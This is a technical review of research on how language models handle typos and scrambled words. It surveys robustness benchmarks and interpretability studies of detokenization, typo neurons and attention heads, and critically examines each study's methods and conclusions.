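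Training data may account for some of this. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that mT5 benefited from having the most training text across the languages they studied. Kodavali and Singh attribute Phi-3.5-mini's 10.6-point loss to its training on synthetic and filtered text, which may contain few typos. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its explanation by training otherwise identical models on different data.

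High accuracy on clean questions doesn't guarantee the smallest loss from typos either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested how well 41 open models assign requests such as "Set an alarm for 7am" to categories. Mistral 7B Instruct had the best overall score on clean requests, but Qwen2.5 7B Instruct lost the least to typos. The comparison used a single random set of typos, so a small lead could disappear with another set.

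### Why some scores rise under noise

Kodavali and Singh report that two models scored higher with typos than without them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. With typos in 10 percent of the words, Gemma 2 2B rose from 7.4 to 22.2 percent, and its instruction-tuned version rose from 9.4 to 28.9 percent. Kodavali and Singh describe these gains as robustness.

The scores on clean questions are suspicious, since guessing among ten options would give about 10 percent. Kodavali and Singh also ran both models on clean questions with modified options, and the scores stayed between 7 and 10 percent as long as the correct option remained in place. All nine sets of noisy questions gave scores between 20 and 30 percent, and within those sets scores fell as typos increased. Most likely, something other than the typos differed between the two batches of runs, such as the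 prompt format or the way the software read the answers.

The other rises are small. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B rose from 25.2 to 27.9 percent. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so the model gained 12 correct answers from a starting score close to chance. The standard error of such a score is about 2 points.

On MMLU, which has thousands of questions, all twelve models scored lower than they did on clean text under all three kinds of error and at all three rates, a total of 108 comparisons. Doubling a letter did the least harm, which makes sense because it leaves every original letter in place. With half the words affected, Phi-4 lost 2.4 points to doubled letters, 6.4 to missing letters and 6.8 to typos.

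### Which tasks suffer most?

Both the MulTypo paper and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* conclude that multi-step maths is especially vulnerable. Qwen3.5 9B's scores in the second paper show how much this depends on the type of error and on guessing. Guessing can help on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, on PIQA, which offers two solutions to an everyday physical problem, and on HellaSwag, which offers four continuations of a text. It doesn't help on GSM8K, which requires the model to produce a number.

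| Benchmark | Clean score | Retention, keyboard slips | Corrected | Retention, swapped letters | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 87.8 | 91% | 80% | 92% | 83% |
| PIQA | 89.2 | 81% | 57% | 81% | 56% |
| HellaSwag | 86.3 | 80% | 72% | 82% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 84% | 84% | 67% | 67% |

After correcting for guessing, maths (GSM8K) was the most resilient of the four tasks to keyboard slips. Guessing hides much of the damage on BoolQ, where corrected retention was lower than on GSM8K in all four open models. With swapped letters, however, corrected retention was lower on GSM8K than on BoolQ in every model.

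Damage to numbers may explain part of the large losses on maths. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* finds that numeric tokens dominate the GSM8K failures. A swap that turns "12" into "21" changes the problem itself. Damaged numbers do not explain all of the loss, because MulTypo does not alter numbers and its maths scores still fall by more than its other scores. The Qwen family's average on MulTypo's maths problems dropped from about 40 to 27 at a typo rate of 70 percent.

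The MulTypo paper also included a harder test of 60 competition maths problems in each of five languages. The Qwen3 models' scores generally fell on this test too, and larger models again held up better. But with only 60 problems per language, one answer changes a score by 1.7 points.

On coding tasks, a model can understand a perturbed question and still lose nearly all its accuracy. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, split words and other word-level changes to HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2 to 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6 to 1.8. The models had copied errors from the prompt into their programs. One wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but can't run.

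### Which languages suffer most?

The MulTypo paper reports average losses for eight languages at a typo rate of 10 percent and concludes that models handle typos best in languages with plenty of training data and the Latin script. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the benchmarks don't cover all languages equally. Bengali is tested on maths problems, where typos lower scores a lot, but not on XNLI, the sentence-comparison task where scores fall least. The reverse is true for Greek.

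Five of the languages have all five types of task:

| Family | English | German | French | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −2.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.0% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% |

Each figure is the share of the clean score lost, so Gemma's negative figure for English means its score rose slightly. Every model family lost the most or nearly the most in Hindi, but Latin script had a large advantage only for Gemma. Qwen lost about as much in English as in Arabic. Human judges found MulTypo's Arabic errors no more natural than random ones, so the Arabic figures may not reflect how people mistype.

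Translation gives clearer evidence that it matters which language contains the typos. Models did better at translating misspelled English into another language than at translating misspelled text in another language into English. The difference was largest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have their own scripts and relatively little training data.

### Do instruction tuning and reasoning help?

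Instruction tuning trains a base model, which has learned only to continue text, to follow requests. It usually raises scores on text without typos, but in the MulTypo tests, instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as their base versions. The tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 on maths at a typo rate of 40 percent.

Kodavali and Singh's MMLU results are evenly split on whether instruction-tuned models handle typos better than base models. With typos in half the words, the tuned version lost less accuracy than the base version for Gemma 2 2B (4.6 points against 5.0) and Mistral 7B (5.7 against 6.4), but more for Gemma 7B (6.6 against 3.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (7.1 against 5.8). Their conclusion that instruction-tuned models are more resilient comes from a different test, which measures whether a model follows a changed instruction (for example, a ban on semicolons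 instead of commas) rather than how well it handles typos.

In the MulTypo tests, adding up to three solved examples to the prompt raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled questions stayed almost the same.

Results conflict on whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason before answering questions with typos, deleted stop words or extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a small but statistically significant difference. But GPT-5.4 lost more in thinking mode than in standard mode, under both keyboard slips and swapped letters. Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an error, but also more steps in which to build on a misreading. Romanou and colleagues also found that perturbations lowered the quality of Claude's reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

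These figures for Claude exclude questions for which the software couldn't extract an answer. The main results include those questions, and there the same three perturbations lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. Part of this larger drop could come from badly formatted answers rather than wrong ones, though the two calculations may also weight the benchmarks differently.

### Brittleness, difficulty and rankings

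Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of questions and how much from their difficulty. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. The variance of $Y$ over all questions and versions then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_i(p_i) + \operatorname{mean}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

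The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, and the second is large when its answers to the same question switch between right and wrong. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a test has four questions. A model always answers one correctly, always fails another, and answers the other two correctly in half of their versions. Differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question each contribute 0.125 to the variance, so brittleness, the share that comes from versions, is 50 percent. Most of the open models Romanou and colleagues tested were near that level, and the commercial models were above 25 percent.

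These percentages don't measure lost accuracy. A model that correctly answered 95 percent of the versions of every question would have a brittleness of 100 percent, because no question would be consistently harder than another. The score also combines typos with very different changes, such as adding quotation marks or giving the model a persona, so it doesn't measure tolerance of typos alone.

Paraphrases lowered most models' accuracy only slightly, and Llama 3.1 70B even gained about 2 points. GPT-5 was an exception and lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote all of the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions clearer or more uniform. Typos never do this, so the comparison may exaggerate how much better models handle new wording than bad spelling.

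Perturbations can also change which model looks best. A single perturbation altered the ranking of the six open models on a given benchmark in 63 percent of cases. Some of these changes are trivial, since two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. The rank correlation between the clean and perturbed orders averaged 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added newlines, where 1 would mean an identical order. When scores were averaged over all six benchmarks, typos did not change the order of the open models. With the commercial models included, the only change was that Claude Opus 4.5 overtook Qwen3 32B for first place, by 0.4 points.

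## How does a model recover the intended word from a misspelling?

To answer a question about "a youneg swan", a model must either reconstruct "young" from the fragments "you" and "neg" or rely on the other words in the question. Researchers call this reconstruction detokenization. The model's early layers combine a word's tokens into a single representation of the word. Models also need this ability for correctly spelled text, because tokenizers split many rare words, so a model could learn most of it without any typos in its training data.

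### Finding the word in the hidden state

*From Tokens to Words* looks for the intended word inside the model. The experimenters took words that normally form a single token and split them at random into two to five pieces, so that "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word together with the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text. At every layer $l$, they took the representation $h^{(l)}$ at the word's last fragment and looked for the vocabulary entry that matched it best:

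$$\hat{w}^{(l)} = \arg\max_{v}\; e_v \cdot h^{(l)}$$

Here $e_v$ is the vector that the model looks up when it reads token $v$. Retrieval succeeds at layer $l$ if $\hat{w}^{(l)}$ is the original, unsplit word. This is a variant of the logit lens, which usually compares the representation with the model's output vectors to see which word the model is about to predict. The input vectors are more suitable here because the aim is to identify the word the model has just read.

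In a second version, the experimenters added a typo to each word by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. They also tested correctly spelled words that the tokenizer always splits. These have no vector of their own, so the experimenters inserted the representation of the last fragment into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and checked whether it wrote the right one. The results for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, were:

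| Input | Retrieved at the best layer | Retrieved in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split artificially | over 80% | 93% |
| Single-token word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Word that always has several tokens | 64% | 77% |

For artificially split words, retrieval was high from layer 8 and peaked around layer 15. For misspelled words, it peaked at about the same depth. Retrieval then declined, possibly because the model had begun to represent the next word instead.

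Typos roughly halved the success rate at the best layer. Both kinds of damage broke the word into two to five fragments, so the wrong letters probably account for much of the difference.

The model may have understood some of the 60 percent of misspelled words that it failed to retrieve. If the closest vocabulary entry to a misspelled "development" is "develop", retrieval has failed, but most of the meaning is there. Llama 2 7B also dates from 2023, and the newer Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did better on typos. The figure in the last column uses a looser criterion, since the right word has to come first in only one of the 32 layers.

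The fragments alone were usually enough for the model to retrieve these words. In the original tests, each word came with preceding text that could have helped the model guess it, but retrieval rates were only slightly lower when the experimenters repeated the tests without that text.

A separate test supports looking at the last fragment. The experimenters trained a simple classifier to tell real words from nonsense words made of shuffled fragments, using the model's internal representations. It reached 89 percent accuracy with the last fragment but only 61 percent with the one before it, compared with 50 percent for chance.

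### How the fragments combine

Attention has to combine the fragments, because the feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. *From Tokens to Words* found that in layers 1 and 2 of Llama 2 7B (counting the first layer as 0), the second token of a two-token word attends strongly to the first, much more than a single-token word attends to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17 the pattern reverses, and the second token attends less to the preceding token than a single-token word does. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found a related change in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where information about the individual tokens fades in the early layers at the last position of a multi-token word.

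Attention weights show where a model gets information, but not whether that information matters. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested whether it does by patching activations between matched pairs of split words. For example, Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". Since the last fragment is the same, any difference at that position must come from the first fragment, through attention. They copied layer 1's attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how much closer the last fragment's later representation came to that of an intact "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this one change closed 53 percent of the gap.

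In a second set of pairs, the words shared their first fragment instead, such as "folder" (split into "fo" and "lder") and "food" ("fo" and "od"). For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's feed-forward part closed 53 percent. Attention therefore supplies information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last fragment.

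Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the attention effect was specific to split words. On a measure that suits both cases, the same kind of patch closed 51 percent of the gap for split words and 6 percent for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". So layer 1's attention matters much more when there are fragments to join.

They found the same division of labour in twelve models, although the number of layers involved varied. Models that use rotary encoding to represent the relative distance between tokens, including the Llama models, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

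The patching result at layer 2 is compatible with *From Tokens to Words*, which finds the word reliably only from layer 8, because the two experiments measure different things. Patching shows when the last position contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish reconstructing the word. The logit lens detects the word only once the representation resembles its entry in the vocabulary, which can happen much later.

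### What the feed-forward layers contribute

*From Tokens to Words* also applied the logit lens to what each feed-forward layer added at the end of a misspelled word. In 70 percent of cases, at least one layer's contribution matched the intended word, usually a few layers before the word emerged in the running representation.

To test whether these contributions were necessary, the experimenters split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and set to zero only the contributions that matched the whole word. This affected about 5 percent of layers but reduced retrieval from 85 to 18 percent. Removing the same number of random contributions had almost no effect.

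When asked for the capitals of countries, Llama 2 7B was right 95 percent of the time if the country's name was intact and 88 percent if it was split in two. Removing random feed-forward contributions lowered accuracy on the split names to 74 percent, while removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 percent. The model evidently uses the reconstructed word to find the answer.

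This result doesn't pass the specificity test, because the ablation was not repeated with intact names. A layer that strengthens the representation of a country may help the model recall its capital regardless of how the name is tokenized. The names were also spelled correctly, so the result is about fragmentation, not typos.

*From Tokens to Words* describes the feed-forward layers as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon", but Busigin and Pinter reject the idea of a discrete lookup. When they gradually scaled up layer 1's feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weak evidence against a lookup, since gradually adding a vector retrieved from a store could have the same effect. *From Tokens to Words* also calls its lexicon "soft" and allows several stored vectors to combine into one word, so the two accounts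 are closer than they first appear.

Both accounts rest mainly on evidence from words split into fragments that still spell them exactly. A model can fail to reconstruct even these words. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted sensible next words such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently taking the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". A typo may therefore do more harm when its last fragment doesn't look like the end of a word.

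### How much scrambling can a model undo?

*Word Form Matters* measures how well models recover words as their letters become more disordered. It uses 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and scrambles words of at least ten letters that are normally single tokens. It keeps the first and last letters in place and shuffles a continuous stretch of the inner letters. The scramble ratio is the length of that stretch divided by the number of inner letters. At a ratio of 0.5, "relationship" becomes "relatinioshp".

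The paper's Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore, compares the scrambled word with the original at each layer:

$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(l)} = \frac{x_o^{(l)} \cdot x_s^{(l)}}{\lVert x_o^{(l)} \rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Here $x_o$ is the representation of the original word's single token and $x_s$ is that of the scrambled word's last fragment. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike the retrieval test in *From Tokens to Words*, this score can measure a partial match.

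The experimenters tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. At layer 0, scrambled words bore no relation to the originals, however mild the scrambling. The scores then rose with depth. By the final layer, words with a scramble ratio of 0.25 had recovered almost perfectly, according to the paper, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. (The paper also puts the gap at 30 percent, which would place the mildly scrambled words between 0.7 and 0.8, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.)

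A score of 0.5 may represent very little recovery. Busigin and Pinter used a similar measure on another model and found that a split word had an average similarity of about 0.43 to a different word that merely shared one of its fragments.

When scrambling a word lowered its SemRecScore, the model's predictions for the following text usually moved further from those it made after the intact word. Among the pairs the experimenters compared, this was true of nearly all those with the largest differences in scrambling.

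In the 70B model, the scores of heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. *Word Form Matters* suggests that large models reinterpret such words as something unrelated.

### Do models rely on letters or on context?

To measure the role of context, *Word Form Matters* replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the surrounding words with underscores. The scores hardly changed. They fell slightly for mildly scrambled words when no context remained, and more context did not noticeably help even with fully scrambled words. The paper therefore claims that models, unlike human readers, don't turn to context when a word's form becomes unreliable.

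The experiment did not include human readers, so the human half of the comparison comes from earlier research. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) also describes how readers use the surrounding words to compensate for distorted ones. People's use of context has limits too. The article says that readers slow down, and that comprehension breaks down when the scrambling is extreme or the words are hard to predict.

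The experiment probably makes context look less useful than it is, partly because the words it uses are long. "Relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship", so the rest of the sentence adds little. Context should matter more for short words such as "form" and "from", which have the same inner letters in a different order.

The other limitation is that the experimenters measured recovery at the last fragment of the misspelled word. Attention can't draw on later words, so the representation of "youneg" at that point can't include information from "swan", and SemRecScore doesn't capture any help that "swan" gives. The model can still combine the two words at "swan" or later, before it answers. This may be one reason models can answer correctly even when the intended word never appears clearly at the misspelled position. The same limitation applies to the retrieval rates in *From Tokens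 to Words*.

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* estimates how often readers of scrambled English need context. In the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of text and speech, only 1,372 distinct words, about 0.12 percent of the vocabulary, have the same first letter, last letter and set of inner letters as another word. But many of them are common. They occur about 1,800 times each on average and make up roughly 2.5 percent of the running text.

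The study then hid these ambiguous words and had BERT, an older language model, use the rest of the sentence to choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.58 percent of about 2.55 million sentences. This shows that context contains enough information to settle most ambiguous cases, but not that current models use it when they process scrambled text. BERT also had an easier task, because it could use the words on both sides of the hidden word and the rest of the sentence was spelled correctly.

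Garg and Beck (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", or shuffled their inner letters. Deletion and replacement did more harm than shuffling, so a misspelled word's letters clearly help the model, and context can't fully replace them. But the models still answered some questions correctly after deletions, so the rest of the question was sometimes enough.

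Garg and Beck also patched clean activations into runs with shuffled letters or replaced words. In the early layers, the patches had the most effect at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, they had more effect at the intact words, and finally at the position where the model produces its answer. This fits the idea that a misspelled word is interpreted partly at later positions, but doesn't prove it, because the model might have already reconstructed the word before passing it to the intact positions.

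Moffett and Dhingra (2025) found in *Close or Cloze?* that open models that were better at recovering altered words without context also tended to be better at recovering them in context. Tsuji and colleagues attribute some typo correction to middle-layer neurons that draw on wider context.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than *Word Form Matters* makes. A model recovers a long, mildly misspelled word mainly from its letters, and context matters more when the letters fit several words or the word is missing.

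### A head that merges fragments

*Word Form Matters* also looks for the attention heads that process word form. For each head, it adds up the attention that a word's last token gives to all the word's tokens, including itself. This total rises with scrambling in all three models, which the paper takes as a sign that heavily scrambled words need more processing. But part of the rise may occur because scrambling splits a one-token word into several tokens, so the sum covers more positions.

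In the lowest layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, heads 2 and 3 consistently attended to the fragments of scrambled words. When a word was intact, heads in this layer attended little to its form. The experimenters only observed attention and did not switch the heads off.

A small exploratory study of Llama 3.2 1B used ablation and singled out attention head 3 in the first layer. When asked what "comptuer" means, the model normally described a computer. With that head's output set to zero, it answered that the word was a verb meaning "to be a part of something". The ablation had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

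The experimenter then tested each head in turn on words whose first two letters had been swapped. The model had to continue the text with either the corrected word or the misspelling, and the experimenter measured the difference between its scores for the two. Only head 3 in the first layer had a large effect on this difference. Ablating the first few feed-forward layers also greatly impaired the model, but it did so on all kinds of text, so the result showed nothing specific about typos.

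This test used misspelled words, whereas the ablations in *From Tokens to Words* used correctly spelled fragments. But it covered only one small model and one kind of typo, and only examples that the model corrected before the ablation. The words had almost no surrounding context, so we can't tell from the result how much the head matters in a full question. The test might also have missed other heads that matter, because models often have backup heads that compensate when one is missing.

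It is also unclear what the head passes on. When the experimenter translated its output into vocabulary tokens, the earlier fragments rarely appeared. The most likely tokens usually began with the last letter of the previous fragment, which suggests that the head transmits some information about spelling.

The evidence suggests that the head specialises in merging word fragments, since it also joins the pieces of rare words that are spelled correctly. Ablating it has little effect on clean text, which may be because most ordinary words are single tokens and have no fragments to merge. Without a control using artificially split words, the study can't show that the head responds to the typos themselves.

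## Are some neurons and attention heads specialised in handling typos?

Tsuji and colleagues searched ten models for neurons and attention heads that respond specifically to typos, using artificially split words as a control. They expected these components to repair typos using the other fragments of the same word ("local context") and the rest of the text ("global context").

### Naming words from misspelled definitions

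Tsuji and colleagues chose the task of naming words from their definitions because it depends on knowing words and needs little reasoning. They took 62,643 word-definition pairs from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 model, they kept the 5,000 pairs for which the model gave the correct word the highest probability. Llama 3.2 1B couldn't answer that many correctly, so they used only 1,000 pairs for each Llama model.

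With one typo in the most important word of each definition, larger models usually did better:

| Family | Accuracy with one typo, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 86%, 93%, 95% |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 69%, 90%, 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 92%, 92%, 95%, 96% |

The larger models' advantage may come partly from where the typos were placed. The study put typos in the words that mattered most to the smallest model in each family, and larger models may have relied more on other words. Comparisons between families are even less reliable, because the families answered different sets of questions.

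Some of the wrong answers suggest how typos cause errors. Given "a thin porzridge (usually oatmeal or cornmeal)", Gemma 2 9B answered "porridge" instead of "gruel". For "a native or inhabitant of Srind", it answered "Sringi" instead of "Sindhi". "Sindhi" contains "Sind", so the extra "r" corrupted letters the model needed to copy as well as a word it needed to interpret.

### How to find a typo neuron

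To find neurons that respond to typos, Tsuji and colleagues ran each model on a clean, a misspelled and an artificially split version of every definition. For each neuron $n$, they averaged its activation over the tokens of the altered word and the position just before the answer, and then over all the definitions. If $s_n^{X}$ is this average for version $X$, the neuron's typo score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

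Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on misspelled definitions, 0.2 on clean ones and 0.8 on split ones. Its activation is 0.7 higher on misspelled definitions than on clean ones, but splitting the word is enough to produce 0.6 of that rise, so the neuron's score is only 0.1.

Tsuji and colleagues call the 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. A few neurons scored far above the rest, while most scored close to zero. This uneven spread is more informative than the label, since every ranking has a top 0.5 percent whether or not any neurons specialise in typos.

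The control matches the number of fragments but not their content. For example, "youneg" produces the misleading fragment "you", while the split version of "young" contains only "y" and "oung". If typos tend to produce more misleading fragments than random splits, some typo neurons may respond to those fragments rather than to the misspelling. The score also uses raw activations, so layers with generally larger activations may be overrepresented among the typo neurons.

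### Early, middle and late layers

Gemma 2 has many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth. All three families also have many in the layers between.

Tsuji and colleagues interpret this pattern using earlier work on what different layers do. Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed that early layers join tokens into words (detokenization), middle layers build features from the wider context and then turn them into predictions, and late layers remove noise from the prediction. Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported that late layers also convert words back into tokens. Tsuji and colleagues therefore suggest that Gemma 2 uses local context to repair typos while assembling words, and that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 do so while converting words back into tokens. They attribute repair from global context to the middle layers.

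The explanation for the late layers is hard to reconcile with how information moves through a model. A repair made at "neg" can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to the answer position, and few layers remain in the last fifth of the network. Late neurons could still affect the answer by acting at the answer position, but then they are not repairing "young" from its fragments. The typo score averages over both positions, so it can't show where a neuron is active.

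The evidence for global context is also indirect. Tsuji and colleagues never removed or changed the surrounding words to see whether the middle-layer neurons depended on them. *Word Form Matters* did remove context and found little effect, but only at the scrambled word. The papers therefore don't directly contradict each other, but neither shows that middle-layer typo neurons use context to repair words.

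The location of typo neurons also differed between correct and incorrect answers. For each Gemma 2 model, Tsuji and colleagues took 100 definitions that the model answered correctly despite a typo and 100 that it got wrong because of one, then identified typo neurons separately for each group. In the 9B and 27B models, the early layers contained more of the typo neurons when the answer was wrong. In all three models, the layers 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network contained more of them when the answer was right.

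In the two larger Gemma models, early typo neurons were more common in failures, which counts against the idea that they mainly repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that fix typos from neurons that typos disrupt. The comparison is also only a correlation. Typos that cause wrong answers may produce stranger fragments, which could activate different neurons whether or not those neurons affect the answer.

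Largely the same neurons responded to 16 typos as to one, but more strongly. Agreement between the two neuron rankings ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the models, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Tsuji and colleagues counted every neuron that exceeded the threshold set with one typo, most models had many more typo neurons with 16 typos than with one, but Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B did not. Tsuji and colleagues take this to mean that larger models can fix any number of typos with the same neurons, but additional typos may simply disturb large models less.

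### What happens without the typo neurons?

Tsuji and colleagues expected that switching off the typo neurons would greatly reduce accuracy on misspelled definitions but not on clean ones. They used 100 definitions to identify the neurons, then tested the model on the rest with those neurons switched off. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Each cell in the three middle columns gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo. The last column gives retention in each of the three conditions.

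| Model | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100, 86 | 98, 87 | 84, 73 | 86%, 89%, 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100, 93 | 99, 96 | 93, 90 | 93%, 97%, 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100, 95 | 98, 94 | 96, 91 | 95%, 96%, 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100, 69 | 91, 61 | 73, 46 | 69%, 67%, 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100, 90 | 97, 89 | 87, 79 | 90%, 92%, 91% |
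| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, 94 | 99, 93 | 83, 80 | 94%, 94%, 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100, 92 | 99, 91 | 84, 71 | 92%, 92%, 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100, 92 | 98, 92 | 86, 80 | 92%, 94%, 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100, 95 | 99, 94 | 92, 82 | 95%, 95%, 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100, 96 | 99, 96 | 93, 85 | 96%, 97%, 91% |

The paper's main text focuses on Gemma 2, whose typo neurons fail the specificity test. Without them, the 2B model lost 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones, so its retention hardly changed. Retention rose in the 9B model and stayed the same in the 27B model. In Gemma, the ablation therefore shows only that these neurons help the model name words, whether or not the definition contains a typo. It does not establish Tsuji and colleagues' conclusion that a small number of typo neurons play an important role in fixing typos.

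The results for the other models, in an appendix, are less uniform. Accuracy on both kinds of definition fell in every model, and Tsuji and colleagues describe the results as consistent with those for Gemma. But retention fell by 5 to 7 points in three of the four Qwen models and by 6 points in Llama 3.2 1B. Each Qwen model was tested on thousands of definitions, so the Qwen drops are too large to be due to the choice of test definitions. They could still depend on the particular typos, since Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

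The models answered every clean definition correctly before any neurons were turned off, so ablation could only lower clean accuracy, while on misspelled definitions it could also turn wrong answers into right ones. For example, Gemma 2 9B went from 93 to 96 percent on misspelled definitions when random neurons were off. This tends to raise retention whichever neurons are off, so it is fairer to compare the effect of turning off typo neurons with that of turning off random neurons than with the intact model. On that comparison, the three Qwen models still show drops of 6 to 7 points and Llama 3.2 1B a drop of 4.

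Conversely, retention in accuracy can fall even when an ablation weakens all correct answers equally, because correct answers with narrow leads are easier to overturn. Comparing with random ablation doesn't rule this out, because random ablation did much less damage. In Qwen 2.5 3B, it lowered clean accuracy by 1 point, while ablating the typo neurons lowered it by 16.

General damage doesn't always lower retention, though. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B lost about as much clean accuracy as Qwen 2.5 3B, but their retention rose slightly. The Qwen results are therefore some evidence that part of what the typo neurons do is specific to typos, but they need confirmation from answer probabilities or from random ablation that lowers clean accuracy equally.

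Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons don't act exclusively on typos and may also process general features of grammar or word structure (morphology). The losses on clean definitions clearly support the first claim, but the second is a guess, because naming words was the only task they tested. The losses may also have a simpler cause. Typo neurons are by definition highly active on at least some text, so setting them to zero probably changes the model's computation more than switching off random neurons, many of which may have been nearly inactive.

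Tsuji and colleagues also report ablation accuracy only on clean and misspelled definitions, not on the split definitions that were essential for finding the neurons. If switching off typo neurons harmed answers to the split "y", "oung" as much as answers to the misspelled "you", "neg", the neurons would be helping with fragmentation and not with typos.

### Heads that change what they attend to

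For attention heads, Tsuji and colleagues measured how narrowly each head focuses. At a position where a head can attend to $m$ tokens with weights $P$, its focus is

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U_m)}{\log_2 m} = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log_2 m}$$

where $U_m$ is an even spread over the $m$ tokens, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ is from that spread, and $H(P)$ is the entropy of the weights in bits. Focus is 1 if all the attention goes to one token and 0 if every token gets the same amount. With four tokens, a head that divides its attention equally between two of them has a focus of 0.5.

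They summed each head's focus over all positions, averaged the sums over all definitions, and calculated a typo score $\Delta_h$ as they did for neurons. A positive score is meant to indicate a head that focuses more narrowly when there is a typo, and a negative score a head that spreads its attention more widely. The typo heads are the 1.5 percent of heads with the largest scores in either direction.

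The most negative scores were about ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that attention heads fix typos by attending broadly to the context rather than focusing on specific tokens.

A negative score doesn't show that typos widen a head's attention, because the calculation subtracts the larger of the two control values. This makes positive scores harder to get and negative scores easier. Suppose a head scores 0.5 on misspelled text, 0.5 on clean text and 0.6 on split text. Its typo score is −0.1, although it scores the same on misspelled and clean text. Some of the typo heads may therefore react to artificial splitting and not to typos. A test for wider attention would have to subtract the smaller control value instead.

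Tsuji and colleagues examined three heads in detail, and one has a similar problem. They gave Gemma 2 9B the definition "not refined or processed", with the last word misspelled as "pbrocessed". A head in layer 30 attended to unusual splits in both the misspelled and the artificially split text, so it seems to respond to fragmentation. A head in layer 5 linked words with related meanings, which they consider a typical way of using wider context to fix a typo. A head in layer 2 attended to sentence boundaries. They stated in an earlier preprint that typos damage this head, but the published version leaves open whether it also detects them.

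### What happens without the typo heads?

Ablating attention heads is informative in only five of the ten models. In the other five, all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, switching off 1.5 percent of the heads reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 18 percent or less, whether the heads were typo heads or random ones. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these models became unstable without some of their heads because they were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But they note that the models that coped better were also trained without dropout.

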